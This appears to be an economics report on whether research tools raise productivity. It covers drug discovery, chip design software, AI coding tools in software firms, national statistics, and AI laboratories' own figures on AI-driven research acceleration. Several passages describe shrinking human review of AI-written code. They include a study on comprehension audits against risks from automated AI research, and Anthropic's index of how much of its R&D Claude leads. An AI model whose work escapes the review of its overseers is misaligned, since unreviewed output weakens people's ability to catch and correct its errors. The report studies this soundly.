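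Records of staff time would test the 2021 theory more directly. Under the theory, the example firm's timesheets would show 10 of its 100 staff working on the new process for two years. If they showed all 100 making goods throughout, the fall in output would need another explanation.

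## Faster research tools in drug discovery and chip design

Factories and offices use new tools to produce more of what they already make. Research produces discoveries, so a research tool can benefit people who never use it. If a better microscope lets biologists find the cause of a disease two years sooner, patients can benefit from that discovery sooner even if their hospital never buys the microscope.

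Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, use this difference to ask how long an invention keeps raising productivity growth. The light bulb, their simplest example, helped people see their work and avoid accidents, but it raised productivity growth only while it was spreading, as in the diffusion formula for electrification. The dynamo was a general-purpose technology, so it kept prompting further inventions, whose temporary boosts overlapped for decades. The compound microscope was an invention of a method of invention, meaning a tool or practice that makes research more efficient. Griliches saw the same quality in hybrid corn in 1957, because hybridisation gave plant breeders a way to create new varieties.

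Baily and colleagues also list the printing press, the DNA sequencer and the corporate laboratory as inventions of a method of invention. Computers are both an invention of this kind and a general-purpose technology. A general-purpose technology has to spread through much of the economy, whereas a few thousand scientists with microscopes can be enough to change medicine.

Baily and colleagues think there is a strong case that generative AI is an invention of a method of invention. They give examples of how it could help research, such as repairing imperfect images, but their broader indicators mostly show how much researchers use it. People in scientific occupations made 6.4% of the requests to Anthropic's Claude while holding 0.9% of American jobs. On earnings calls from 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research. Computers were also in wide use when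 Solow observed that they did not show up in the productivity statistics. Baily and colleagues accept that credible evidence on how generative AI affects the efficiency of scientific research is still missing.

### New drugs per dollar of research

To find a drug, researchers usually choose a biological target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and look for a chemical that acts on it. They make or collect many candidates, screen them for activity, and test the best ones in cells and animals. Human trials come last, in three phases: phase I mainly tests safety, phase II gives early evidence of whether the drug works, and phase III tests it on many more patients.

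Most of the laboratory steps in drug discovery became much faster or cheaper between 1950 and 2010. The drug-industry researcher Jack Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that, over the same period, the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion dollars of industry research fell roughly a hundredfold after inflation. That amounts to halving about every nine years. Scannell and three co-authors had named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling Moore's law backwards, after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

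According to the 2012 paper, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The paper also reported that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and that the cost of screening chemicals against a protein had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s.

The number of approvals stayed at roughly 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while the cost of each one grew. Approvals are a crude measure of output because they give the same weight to a drug that slightly improves on an old one as to the vaccines that let billions of people return to normal life after COVID-19. The FDA also asks for different evidence now than it did in the 1960s. But Scannell finds similar declines in several other measures, such as the financial return on research, so the choice of measure probably does not explain the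 trend.

Amdahl's law would explain a small gain from faster laboratory work, since human trials still take years. It cannot explain a hundredfold fall, so something else must have become harder or more expensive. The 2012 paper proposed four causes:

- New drugs have to improve on old ones. The paper compared this to a music business in which every new song had to be better than the Beatles and all the Beatles' records were free.
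- Regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax the rules later.
- Companies responded to competition by adding staff and money, even when the extra spending brought little.
- The industry put too much faith in basic research and mass screening, and too little in testing drugs in whole animals and people.

Cheap old drugs accumulate, so they can explain a steady decline in research efficiency. A drug is as effective after its patent expires as before, but generic versions often cost about a tenth as much. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Companies therefore moved to diseases that still lacked good treatments, which were mostly the ones where research had always done badly. Some of the efficiency was also worth losing, because it came from doctors in the 1950s and 1960s testing drugs on patients in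 ways that would horrify people today. Faster chemistry could not replace what they learned that way.

### Why faster screening did not help

Scannell's later work focuses on how researchers choose which drug candidates to test in people. They rely on models of a disease, such as infected mice, tumour cells in a dish or computer programs. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks candidates in the same order as tests in patients would.

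A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose researchers score every candidate with a disease model and take the top scorer into human trials, and that the scores and the real benefits both follow a bell curve. The table gives the top scorer's average real benefit, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Correlation between score and real benefit | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
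|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

If screening scores and true quality are normally distributed, screening 100,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the top scorer's expected advantage over the average candidate by about 35%. Raising the correlation between score and true quality from 0.4 to 0.54 has the same effect. If screening becomes a hundred times faster but the correlation drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the top scorer's expected quality falls from 1.94 to 1.75 standard deviations above average.

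Scannell thinks the models used in drug discovery became less predictive as companies moved to different diseases. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted well, so researchers found good drugs with them. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little reason to look for more, and the good models fell out of commercial use. Researchers kept using poor models for diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, partly because nothing better existed. This explanation fits the long, gradual decline in drug research productivity, but Scannell infers the fall in predictive validity from the diseases that companies moved to and did not measure it year by year.

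Companies also had less reason to improve the slow step than the fast ones. They can patent a new chemical and keep competitors from selling it, but a better disease model mainly shows which biological mechanisms are worth pursuing. Once an early trial confirms a mechanism, competitors can pursue it too without having paid for the model. In 2018 companies had around 1,500 cancer drugs in human trials, chosen with laboratory models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

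### After 2010, and drugs designed with AI

The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals roughly doubled, but approvals per dollar recovered only a small part of their earlier fall. Scannell credits modern genetics, which made it easier to identify patients whose disease has a simple genetic cause. For these diseases, many of them rare, researchers could build models that predicted well. Genetics helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less. Each of the newer drugs also suits fewer patients, so the number of approvals overstates the recovery.

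Gene sequencing had therefore been useful all along, but it could raise the number of new drugs only where researchers could also tell which candidates would work. The upturn came more than 30 years after biologists began sequencing DNA.

Scannell expects AI to help with the chemistry of new drugs but to have a modest effect on the whole industry in the near term. AI systems need reliable training data that resemble the problem, and diseases without good treatments tend to lack such data because the disease models that produce them are poor. He also points out that drug research had used computers for decades while its productivity fell.

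The early results in patients fit this forecast. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the trials that AI-discovered drugs had completed by the end of 2023. In phase I, 21 of 24 drugs (88%) succeeded, compared with an industry average of roughly 40 to 65%. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which was close to the usual rate. Phase I mainly tests safety, which depends heavily on the molecule that AI helps to design. Phase II tests effectiveness, which depends more on whether the drug acts on the right mechanism. But with only ten drugs in phase II, a true success rate as low as 15% or as high as 70% could still have produced four successes. The high success rate in phase I might also partly reflect a preference for familiar targets.

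Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, so trials of the drug test both uses of AI. In a twelve-week trial with 71 patients, which the company and its collaborators published in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres with a placebo. Larger trials have reversed many results from trials this small.

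AI can also shorten the search for treatments by finding new uses for old drugs. Researchers at BenevolentAI used a database of links between scientific findings to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for COVID-19, and American regulators approved that use in 2022. By the end of 2025, however, the regulators had not approved any drug that AI had designed from scratch.

### Computers that help design computers

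Drug companies got less and less from each dollar spent on research, while chip makers kept up a steady pace of progress using a tool that improved along with their product.

In the early 1970s engineers designed chips largely by hand. They drew the circuits on paper, cut the layouts into sheets of coloured film, and shrank these photographically to make patterns for manufacturing. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. The GeForce RTX 4060, an inexpensive recent graphics chip, has 18.9 billion. At ten transistors an hour, one person could lay out the 4004 in about six weeks, but would need almost a million years for the graphics chip.

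Software took over chip design work in stages. Simulators such as SPICE, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 1973, predicted how a circuit would behave before anyone built it. Other programs checked layouts against the factory's rules, and later ones arranged the components and wires. In the 1980s engineers began to describe what a chip should do in a kind of programming language, and software turned the description into circuits. Each generation of chips made this software run faster, and engineers used the faster software to design the next generation. This feedback loop is the closest older parallel to AI laboratories that use their models to build better ones.

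If nothing had worked against the loop, progress would have sped up. Instead, the number of transistors on a chip went on doubling about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They used an equation common to many economic models:

growth = effective number of researchers × research productivity

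If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher's productivity must have fallen to one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern of rising effort and falling research productivity across the industries, products and firms they studied, and concluded that new ideas are getting harder to find. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so the count also includes companies' spending on software and equipment.

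The 18-fold figure probably overstates the growth in research on packing transistors more tightly, since chip companies also spend research money on new products. How closely transistors can be packed depends mostly on manufacturing, while design software lets engineers use the extra space.

The pace was steady partly because of how it was defined. Until about 2003, according to Baily and colleagues, each generation of chips had features 30% smaller in each direction. This halved the area of each transistor, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5. Features then began to shrink much more slowly, because smaller transistors no longer used proportionately less power and chips became too hot. Manufacturers kept the number of transistors rising partly by making chips bigger.

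Scannell disagrees with Bloom and colleagues about what has become scarce. He thinks ideas for new drugs are plentiful, but researchers lack a cheap way to tell which are good. AI tools that propose more ideas would help a field that has run short of them, but in drug discovery they would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

### Faster for good, or only for a time

Baily and colleagues expect an invention of a method of invention to raise productivity growth for a long time, because it makes every later discovery easier. But if discoveries keep getting harder, a single improvement in tools speeds up discovery only temporarily.

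Chip research gives a rough idea of how this works. In about 42 years, density doubled some 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. Suppose a new tool suddenly makes every researcher twice as productive, and effort goes on growing by its usual 7% a year. The doubling time drops at once from two years to one. Engineers then reach the harder problems sooner and slow down again, and t years later the doubling time is

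2 − e^(−0.07t) years

The doubling time is back up to 1.5 years after a decade and 1.75 after two. In the long run the industry returns to its old speed but stays about ten years ahead of where it would have been, because research effort doubles about every ten years anyway. In this model, a research tool that improves only once gives a one-time gain, as the light bulb did, and the pace rises permanently only if the tool keeps improving.

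The model assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, although in practice they may duplicate one another's work. It also assumes that each doubling makes the next one harder by the same percentage.

### Progress without the tools

Bloom and colleagues could measure only the combined effect of better tools and harder problems, so the fall in research productivity does not show that the design tools did little. If tools made each researcher ten times as productive and the problems became 180 times as hard, companies would still have needed 18 times as many researchers.

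In the same model, the long-run pace depends on how fast research effort grows, after adding in the extra work that tools make possible. If tools improved steadily over the period and ended up multiplying each researcher's output by T, then without them

doubling time = 2 × ln(18T) / ln(18) years

| How much tools raised each researcher's output (T) | How much harder the problems became | Doubling time with the tools | Doubling time without them |
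|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 18 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 times | 54 times | 2 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 times | 180 times | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 100 times | 1,800 times | 2 years | 5.2 years |

All four rows fit the historical record equally well, so a steady trend can't show whether the tools made a large difference or none. That would require comparing the record with how the same field would have progressed without the tools, which nobody has observed.

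Shared schedules can also hide productivity gains. From the 1990s, the chip industry published roadmaps with a target date for each new generation of chips, and suppliers timed their products to match. A company with better software could then meet the date with fewer people, which would lower its costs but leave the trend in chip improvement unchanged.

One way to estimate the missing comparison is to work out what a modern project would cost without the tool. The chip industry's roadmaps used to estimate that designing a chip would cost billions of dollars without recent design software and tens of millions with it. These figures overstate the benefit because companies without the software would have designed a simpler chip, or copied more of an old one, rather than pay billions.

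Engineers could also repeat an old project with new tools, for example by using today's software to design a chip as complex as the Intel 4004 and counting the hours. This would keep the difficulty of the problem constant. But today's engineers know more than those of 1971, so some of the time saved might not come from the tools. The result would also be a poor guide to the tools' value for current chips, where the remaining work may be the part that software can't do.

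Comparisons between groups avoid some of these problems. Drug approvals in the 2010s allow a rough comparison, because genetics gave researchers good disease models for some illnesses but not others. Approvals rose largely where the models were good. This is better evidence than the overall trend, though regulators also offer incentives for drugs that treat rare diseases, which may explain part of the rise.

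A laboratory could make a cleaner comparison by giving a new tool to some teams before others, in random order. Early drafts of the paper by Baily and colleagues cited a 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers that seemed to provide such evidence. The study purported to show that AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials, but his own institution and prominent researchers have since questioned whether the work is genuine.

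Losing a tool would also help show how much it matters. In May 2025 the American government told the leading makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China, but it lifted the restriction within about six weeks. Chips take years to develop, so even a complete stop of that length would hardly show in the results.

Even a well-run comparison between teams would probably understate the benefit of a research tool. Teams without the tool can build on the papers and patents of teams that have it, so the tool helps both groups and the gap between them shrinks.

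## AI coding tools in software firms and in national statistics since 2022

Programming leaves a dated record of almost every step, so economists can follow a productivity gain from a single task to a finished product. Many developers store code on GitHub, a website where they can also propose changes to one another's projects. In June 2022 GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, which suggested the next lines as a developer typed. AI agents that edit files and run tests came into wide use in early 2025.

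### Timing single tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on large open-source projects and listed fixes and new features they planned to work on. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task.

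Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can increase without more work getting done, for example by writing wordier code. In this trial, the developers defined each task before the coin flip, so the trial's result depended only on how long the work took.

In one trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

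The conditions were hard for AI. The developers knew their projects well after working on them for an average of five years, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other settings or later models. The tools dated from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest.

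Much of the evidence on AI tools comes from asking their users, so the gap between belief and measurement still matters. According to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*, technical workers who answered a METR survey in May 2026 thought AI had made them about twice as valuable to their employers. They may be right, since the tools had improved, but the trial shows that users can sincerely misjudge even the direction of the effect.

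METR (2026) reported a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took about 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true saving was probably larger.

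METR's study had a problem because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 75% on the other three. Using AI on all ten cuts the total from 40 hours to 28.2, a saving of about 30%. If the developer keeps the three tasks with the largest savings out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

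Agents also made it hard to record time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving every participant the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. That would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of the most enthusiastic AI users might refuse to take part.

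### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the stages of making software. A developer saves related edits as a commit, then opens a pull request asking to add them to the project's repository. A release is a packaged version of the project for users.

The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, since developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. It covered three kinds of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone and submit a finished change. With the effects of all three added together, developers made 180% more commits but worked on only about 50% more projects and put out about 30% more releases.

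These percentages are averages of each person's change, so small contributors count as much as large ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. The national gain in commits is therefore probably well below 180%.

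The release figure is less certain than the others because it covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but by about 1% or less among users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code may be better, or its early users may have been more skilled.

Developers may also adopt tools just as they become busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues studied Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits after developers adopted it. Even if busy periods caused all of that rise, most of the AI effect on commits would remain.

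### What an elasticity of 0.25 does

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a low elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at about 0.25, between the output of one stage and the human work that the next stage needs. At that value, if code becomes 10% cheaper relative to review, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of code to review by only about 2.5%, because extra code is of little use unless someone also checks it and fits it into the project.

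The study's formula holds human work fixed and calculates how much a stage's output rises when it receives A times as much from the stage before:

rise in the next stage = (0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 means that a 1% increase in the earlier stage's output initially raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%. The cube comes from the elasticity of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.

Suppose code has a weight of 0.75 in the next stage's output, and the elasticity of substitution between code and that stage's other inputs is 0.25. If developers write twice as much code and the other inputs stay fixed, the next stage's output rises by a factor of 1.43. Ten times as much code raises it by a factor of 1.59, which is about the most that any amount of code can achieve. If the elasticity were 1, ten times as much code would raise it by a factor of 5.6.

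Applying the formula repeatedly to the effect of autocomplete on lines of code gives the third column of the table.

| Stage | Rise with autocomplete, observed | Rise with autocomplete, from the formula | Rise with all tools, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting value) | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 150% |
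| Repositories worked on | 14% | 13% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 30% |

The close fit is weak evidence for the formula, because Demirer and colleagues chose its two numbers to match these same autocomplete figures. They also assumed the numbers are the same at every stage, and call the model highly stylised. In practice, developers who save time on writing code can spend some of it on review, which would let more of the gain reach later stages.

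muratbuffalo's post on *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a sceptical reading on a computing blog, translates the results into Amdahl's law. It treats commits as the task that speeds up and releases as the whole job, and finds that the share of the work that speeds up, p, is about 35% for all three generations of tools. That would limit the total gain to roughly 1.5 times.

A constant p would suggest a permanent limit, but the finding that p is constant depends on treating commits as the task. If the task is writing lines of code instead, the same arithmetic gives a p of 13% for autocomplete and 25% for all the tools together. Neither calculation measures how developers spend their time, so the evidence that p has stayed constant is weak.

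Released software also needs users. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New browser extensions for Google's Chrome more than doubled over the same period, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration. On the Apple, Android and Chrome stores, Demirer and colleagues also found that total use of each month's new apps in their first three months had not increased. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

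Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are of poor quality or users have trouble finding them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use and improvements to existing apps, where much professional work goes.

### A firm that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told several hundred engineers to double their output, measured in accepted pull requests, within a year. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

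The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if one developer's output rises by 50% after adoption and a colleague's rises by 20% without it, the method attributes a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, to AI. Their main estimate of this factor is 1.46.

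That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give smaller average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

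The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that the gain did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers produced more new features and even more bug fixes, but the data do not show whether those bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code, or how much the extra changes were worth to customers.

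The faster work used more computing. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month, $856 adds about 6% to that cost, so output per unit of labour and tools combined grew slightly less than output per engineer.

### Who reads the code

By April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It kept up mainly by using AI to check code. The table converts the shares He and colleagues report into numbers per 100 pull requests that the company originally handled.

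| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that received written comments from people rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Most of the other human reviews were approvals without comment. Each reviewer seems to have done about as much careful reading as before, so the company doubled its output mostly by requiring less human attention for each change.

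This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures mainly catch problems that appear quickly. If the code is harder to maintain, later productivity will suffer, and current figures will prove too high. That would be the reverse of the J-curve, in which firms build useful assets that the figures miss.

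Other studies find that people often don't check AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests that agents opened in popular GitHub projects, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. When people do review AI code, they may need more time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

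*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined how often people reviewed pull requests in open-source AI research projects. They reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the study reweighted contributors. Among developers who ran many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before such agents existed. The low rate therefore partly reflects which developers use agents most.

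### The dispute over national productivity

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, argue that AI is already visible in US productivity figures. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew by 0.8% a year in 2012–2017 and 2.0% a year in 2017–2024. They attribute half of the growth in 2017–2024, and half of the 1.2-point acceleration, to software and the research behind it.

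Bontadini and colleagues add up the contributions to growth from making software and from using it, as growth accounting did for computers in the 1990s. They expect AI to show up in the statistics much sooner than steam did, because software is already a large share of the economy, while steam engine makers took about a century to reach 4% of GDP.

Bontadini and colleagues count all software, which weakens their argument. A payroll program without any AI adds to the total in the same way as a coding agent. They justify this by noting that developers increasingly make software by training models on data. But their period of faster growth starts in 2017, five years before Copilot, and includes the pandemic, when firms bought a lot of ordinary software for remote work.

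Their figures imply that software added about 1.0 point a year to productivity growth in the later period. If 0.6 of that was an increase, software had added about 0.4 in the earlier period. It accounted for roughly half of productivity growth in both periods. Its contribution more than doubled, but growth from other sources rose about as much, so the figures are not evidence of an effect from AI in particular.

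Forecasts that find little effect use a different method, called task accounting. It starts from the share of work that AI could speed up and estimates the savings. In one example that Bontadini and colleagues give, AI can help with 30% of tasks, firms find it profitable for 20% of those, and it cuts the cost of each by 30%, over ten years:

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.30 / 10 = 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points a year

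The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is only 0.12 points. These forecasts are very sensitive to the assumed share of tasks. If firms found AI profitable for 60% of the exposed tasks instead of 20%, the example would give 0.54 points.

The two estimates treat software investment differently. Task accounting treats software as a way to save labour, so the 0.18 points cover only the cost saving. Bontadini and colleagues treat software as capital, so buying more of it also adds to growth in output per hour, which makes their estimate larger for the same technology. They project that AI could add up to 1 point a year to American labour productivity growth, including the effect of the extra capital.

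Official figures show faster productivity growth but not its cause. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports preliminary data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), released in November. Output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of 2007–2019 but slower than the 2.8% of 1995–2004.

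The timing makes it hard to attribute the acceleration in productivity mainly to coding agents. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates it to the beginning of 2023, about two years before agents came into wide use. BLS now puts growth at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish newspaper report on the November release. Growth thus slowed in the year when agents spread most quickly. Productivity growth varies considerably from year to year, however, so other forces could have hidden a gain from agents.

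BLS (2026) raised its productivity estimates for 2024 and 2025 because it found that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought, while its estimate of output stayed the same. The opposite error is possible for software if statisticians still value the programs that firms write for themselves at the cost of writing them, as they did in the 1990s.

### Which losses may prove temporary

Less of the gain from writing code faster is now lost before release. Supervised agents raised the number of lines written by 741%, more than three times the effect of autocomplete. If agents had only sped up writing code, the formula would predict about 9% more releases, the same as for autocomplete, but the observed gain was 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to agents also helping with commits and pull requests, so that AI speeds up more of the work. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer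 thinks AI tools can also help with later stages that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

Developers also seem to gain more the longer they use AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. Developers could have been learning to use the tools better, as in the French cotton mills, but the tools also improved over the same months. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each new model, but their method found as large an effect for a made-up release date as for the real ones.

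Demirer and colleagues have better evidence on this point. The gain for Copilot users in 2022 did not grow during the months when their model stayed the same. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain levelled off and then rose sharply after Anthropic released a much better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. This pattern resembles that of steam power more than that of cotton spinning, because most of the wait was for a better machine. If so, the early losses should shrink as models improve, but firms can't count on removing them by practice alone.

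Old code is another obstacle. He et al. found that AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. The developers who slowed down in METR's 2025 study were also working on large, mature projects. Old code resembles the line-shaft factories that owners kept because replacing them cost too much. Firms will replace some of it over time, but new code ages too, so the problem will return unless the tools get better at working with old code.

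Whether the review bottleneck is temporary depends on how good automated reviewers are, as at Anthropic. The company that He and colleagues studied removed much of the delay by letting people approve changes without comment and using AI to check them. If the AI checks miss problems that careful human reviewers would have caught, the company has only postponed some of the work.

The lack of users for new apps may last longer. Some apps may find an audience after the three months that Demirer and colleagues measured, but people have limited time for apps, so doubling the number of apps is unlikely to double total use.

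Even if all these losses disappeared, the small size of the software industry would limit its direct effect on national productivity. Bontadini and colleagues put software production at about 4% of GDP in some economies. If every developer adopted AI over four years and output rose by 30%, in line with releases, GDP would rise by 1.2%, or about 0.3 points a year. If output had risen by 180%, in line with commits, software alone would have added 1.8 points a year, most of the 2.2% growth that BLS measures from all sources. An effect larger than 0.3 points would have to come mainly from other industries using the new software, and they may have to reorganise their own work first.

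## AI laboratories, 2024 to 2026

AI laboratories use much of the software they write, so their coding gains do not depend on outside customers finding a new app. Faster coding still has to lead to faster research, and faster research to better models. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for several of these steps, and the reported gains are smaller for measures closer to overall progress.

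### What the laboratories report

The largest gains are on narrow tasks. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. It reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The company warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that real training runs would speed up less.

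Code output has also grown a great deal, though by less. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026, while code per engineer rose eightfold. The introduction to Anthropic's June essay measures the eightfold rise in 2026 against 2021–2025, and the body measures it against 2024. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and grew during 2025, so the two comparisons can't both give exactly eight, though the difference is probably small. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts output in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the old level. If it climbed steadily to that point during the year, the five-year average was about 1.15 times the 2024 level, and an eightfold rise over 2024 was about a sevenfold rise over that average.

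Researchers' estimates of their own output are lower still. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which is roughly two years of progress in one year. In its August Risk Report, the company described its overall research progress as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

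| What Anthropic measured | Result | How |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program | about 52 times | Automated test, April 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | Code records, second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' output | 4 times (median) | Staff poll, March 2026 |
| Pace of AI progress due to AI | less than 2 times | The company's own judgement, August 2026 |

In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads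 a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. Claude either collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and a laboratory could give a quarter of its work to Claude without finishing any sooner. The 26% is also not the p in Amdahl's law, because it describes the mix of work in August 2026, whereas p is a share of working time before the tools arrived.

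OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

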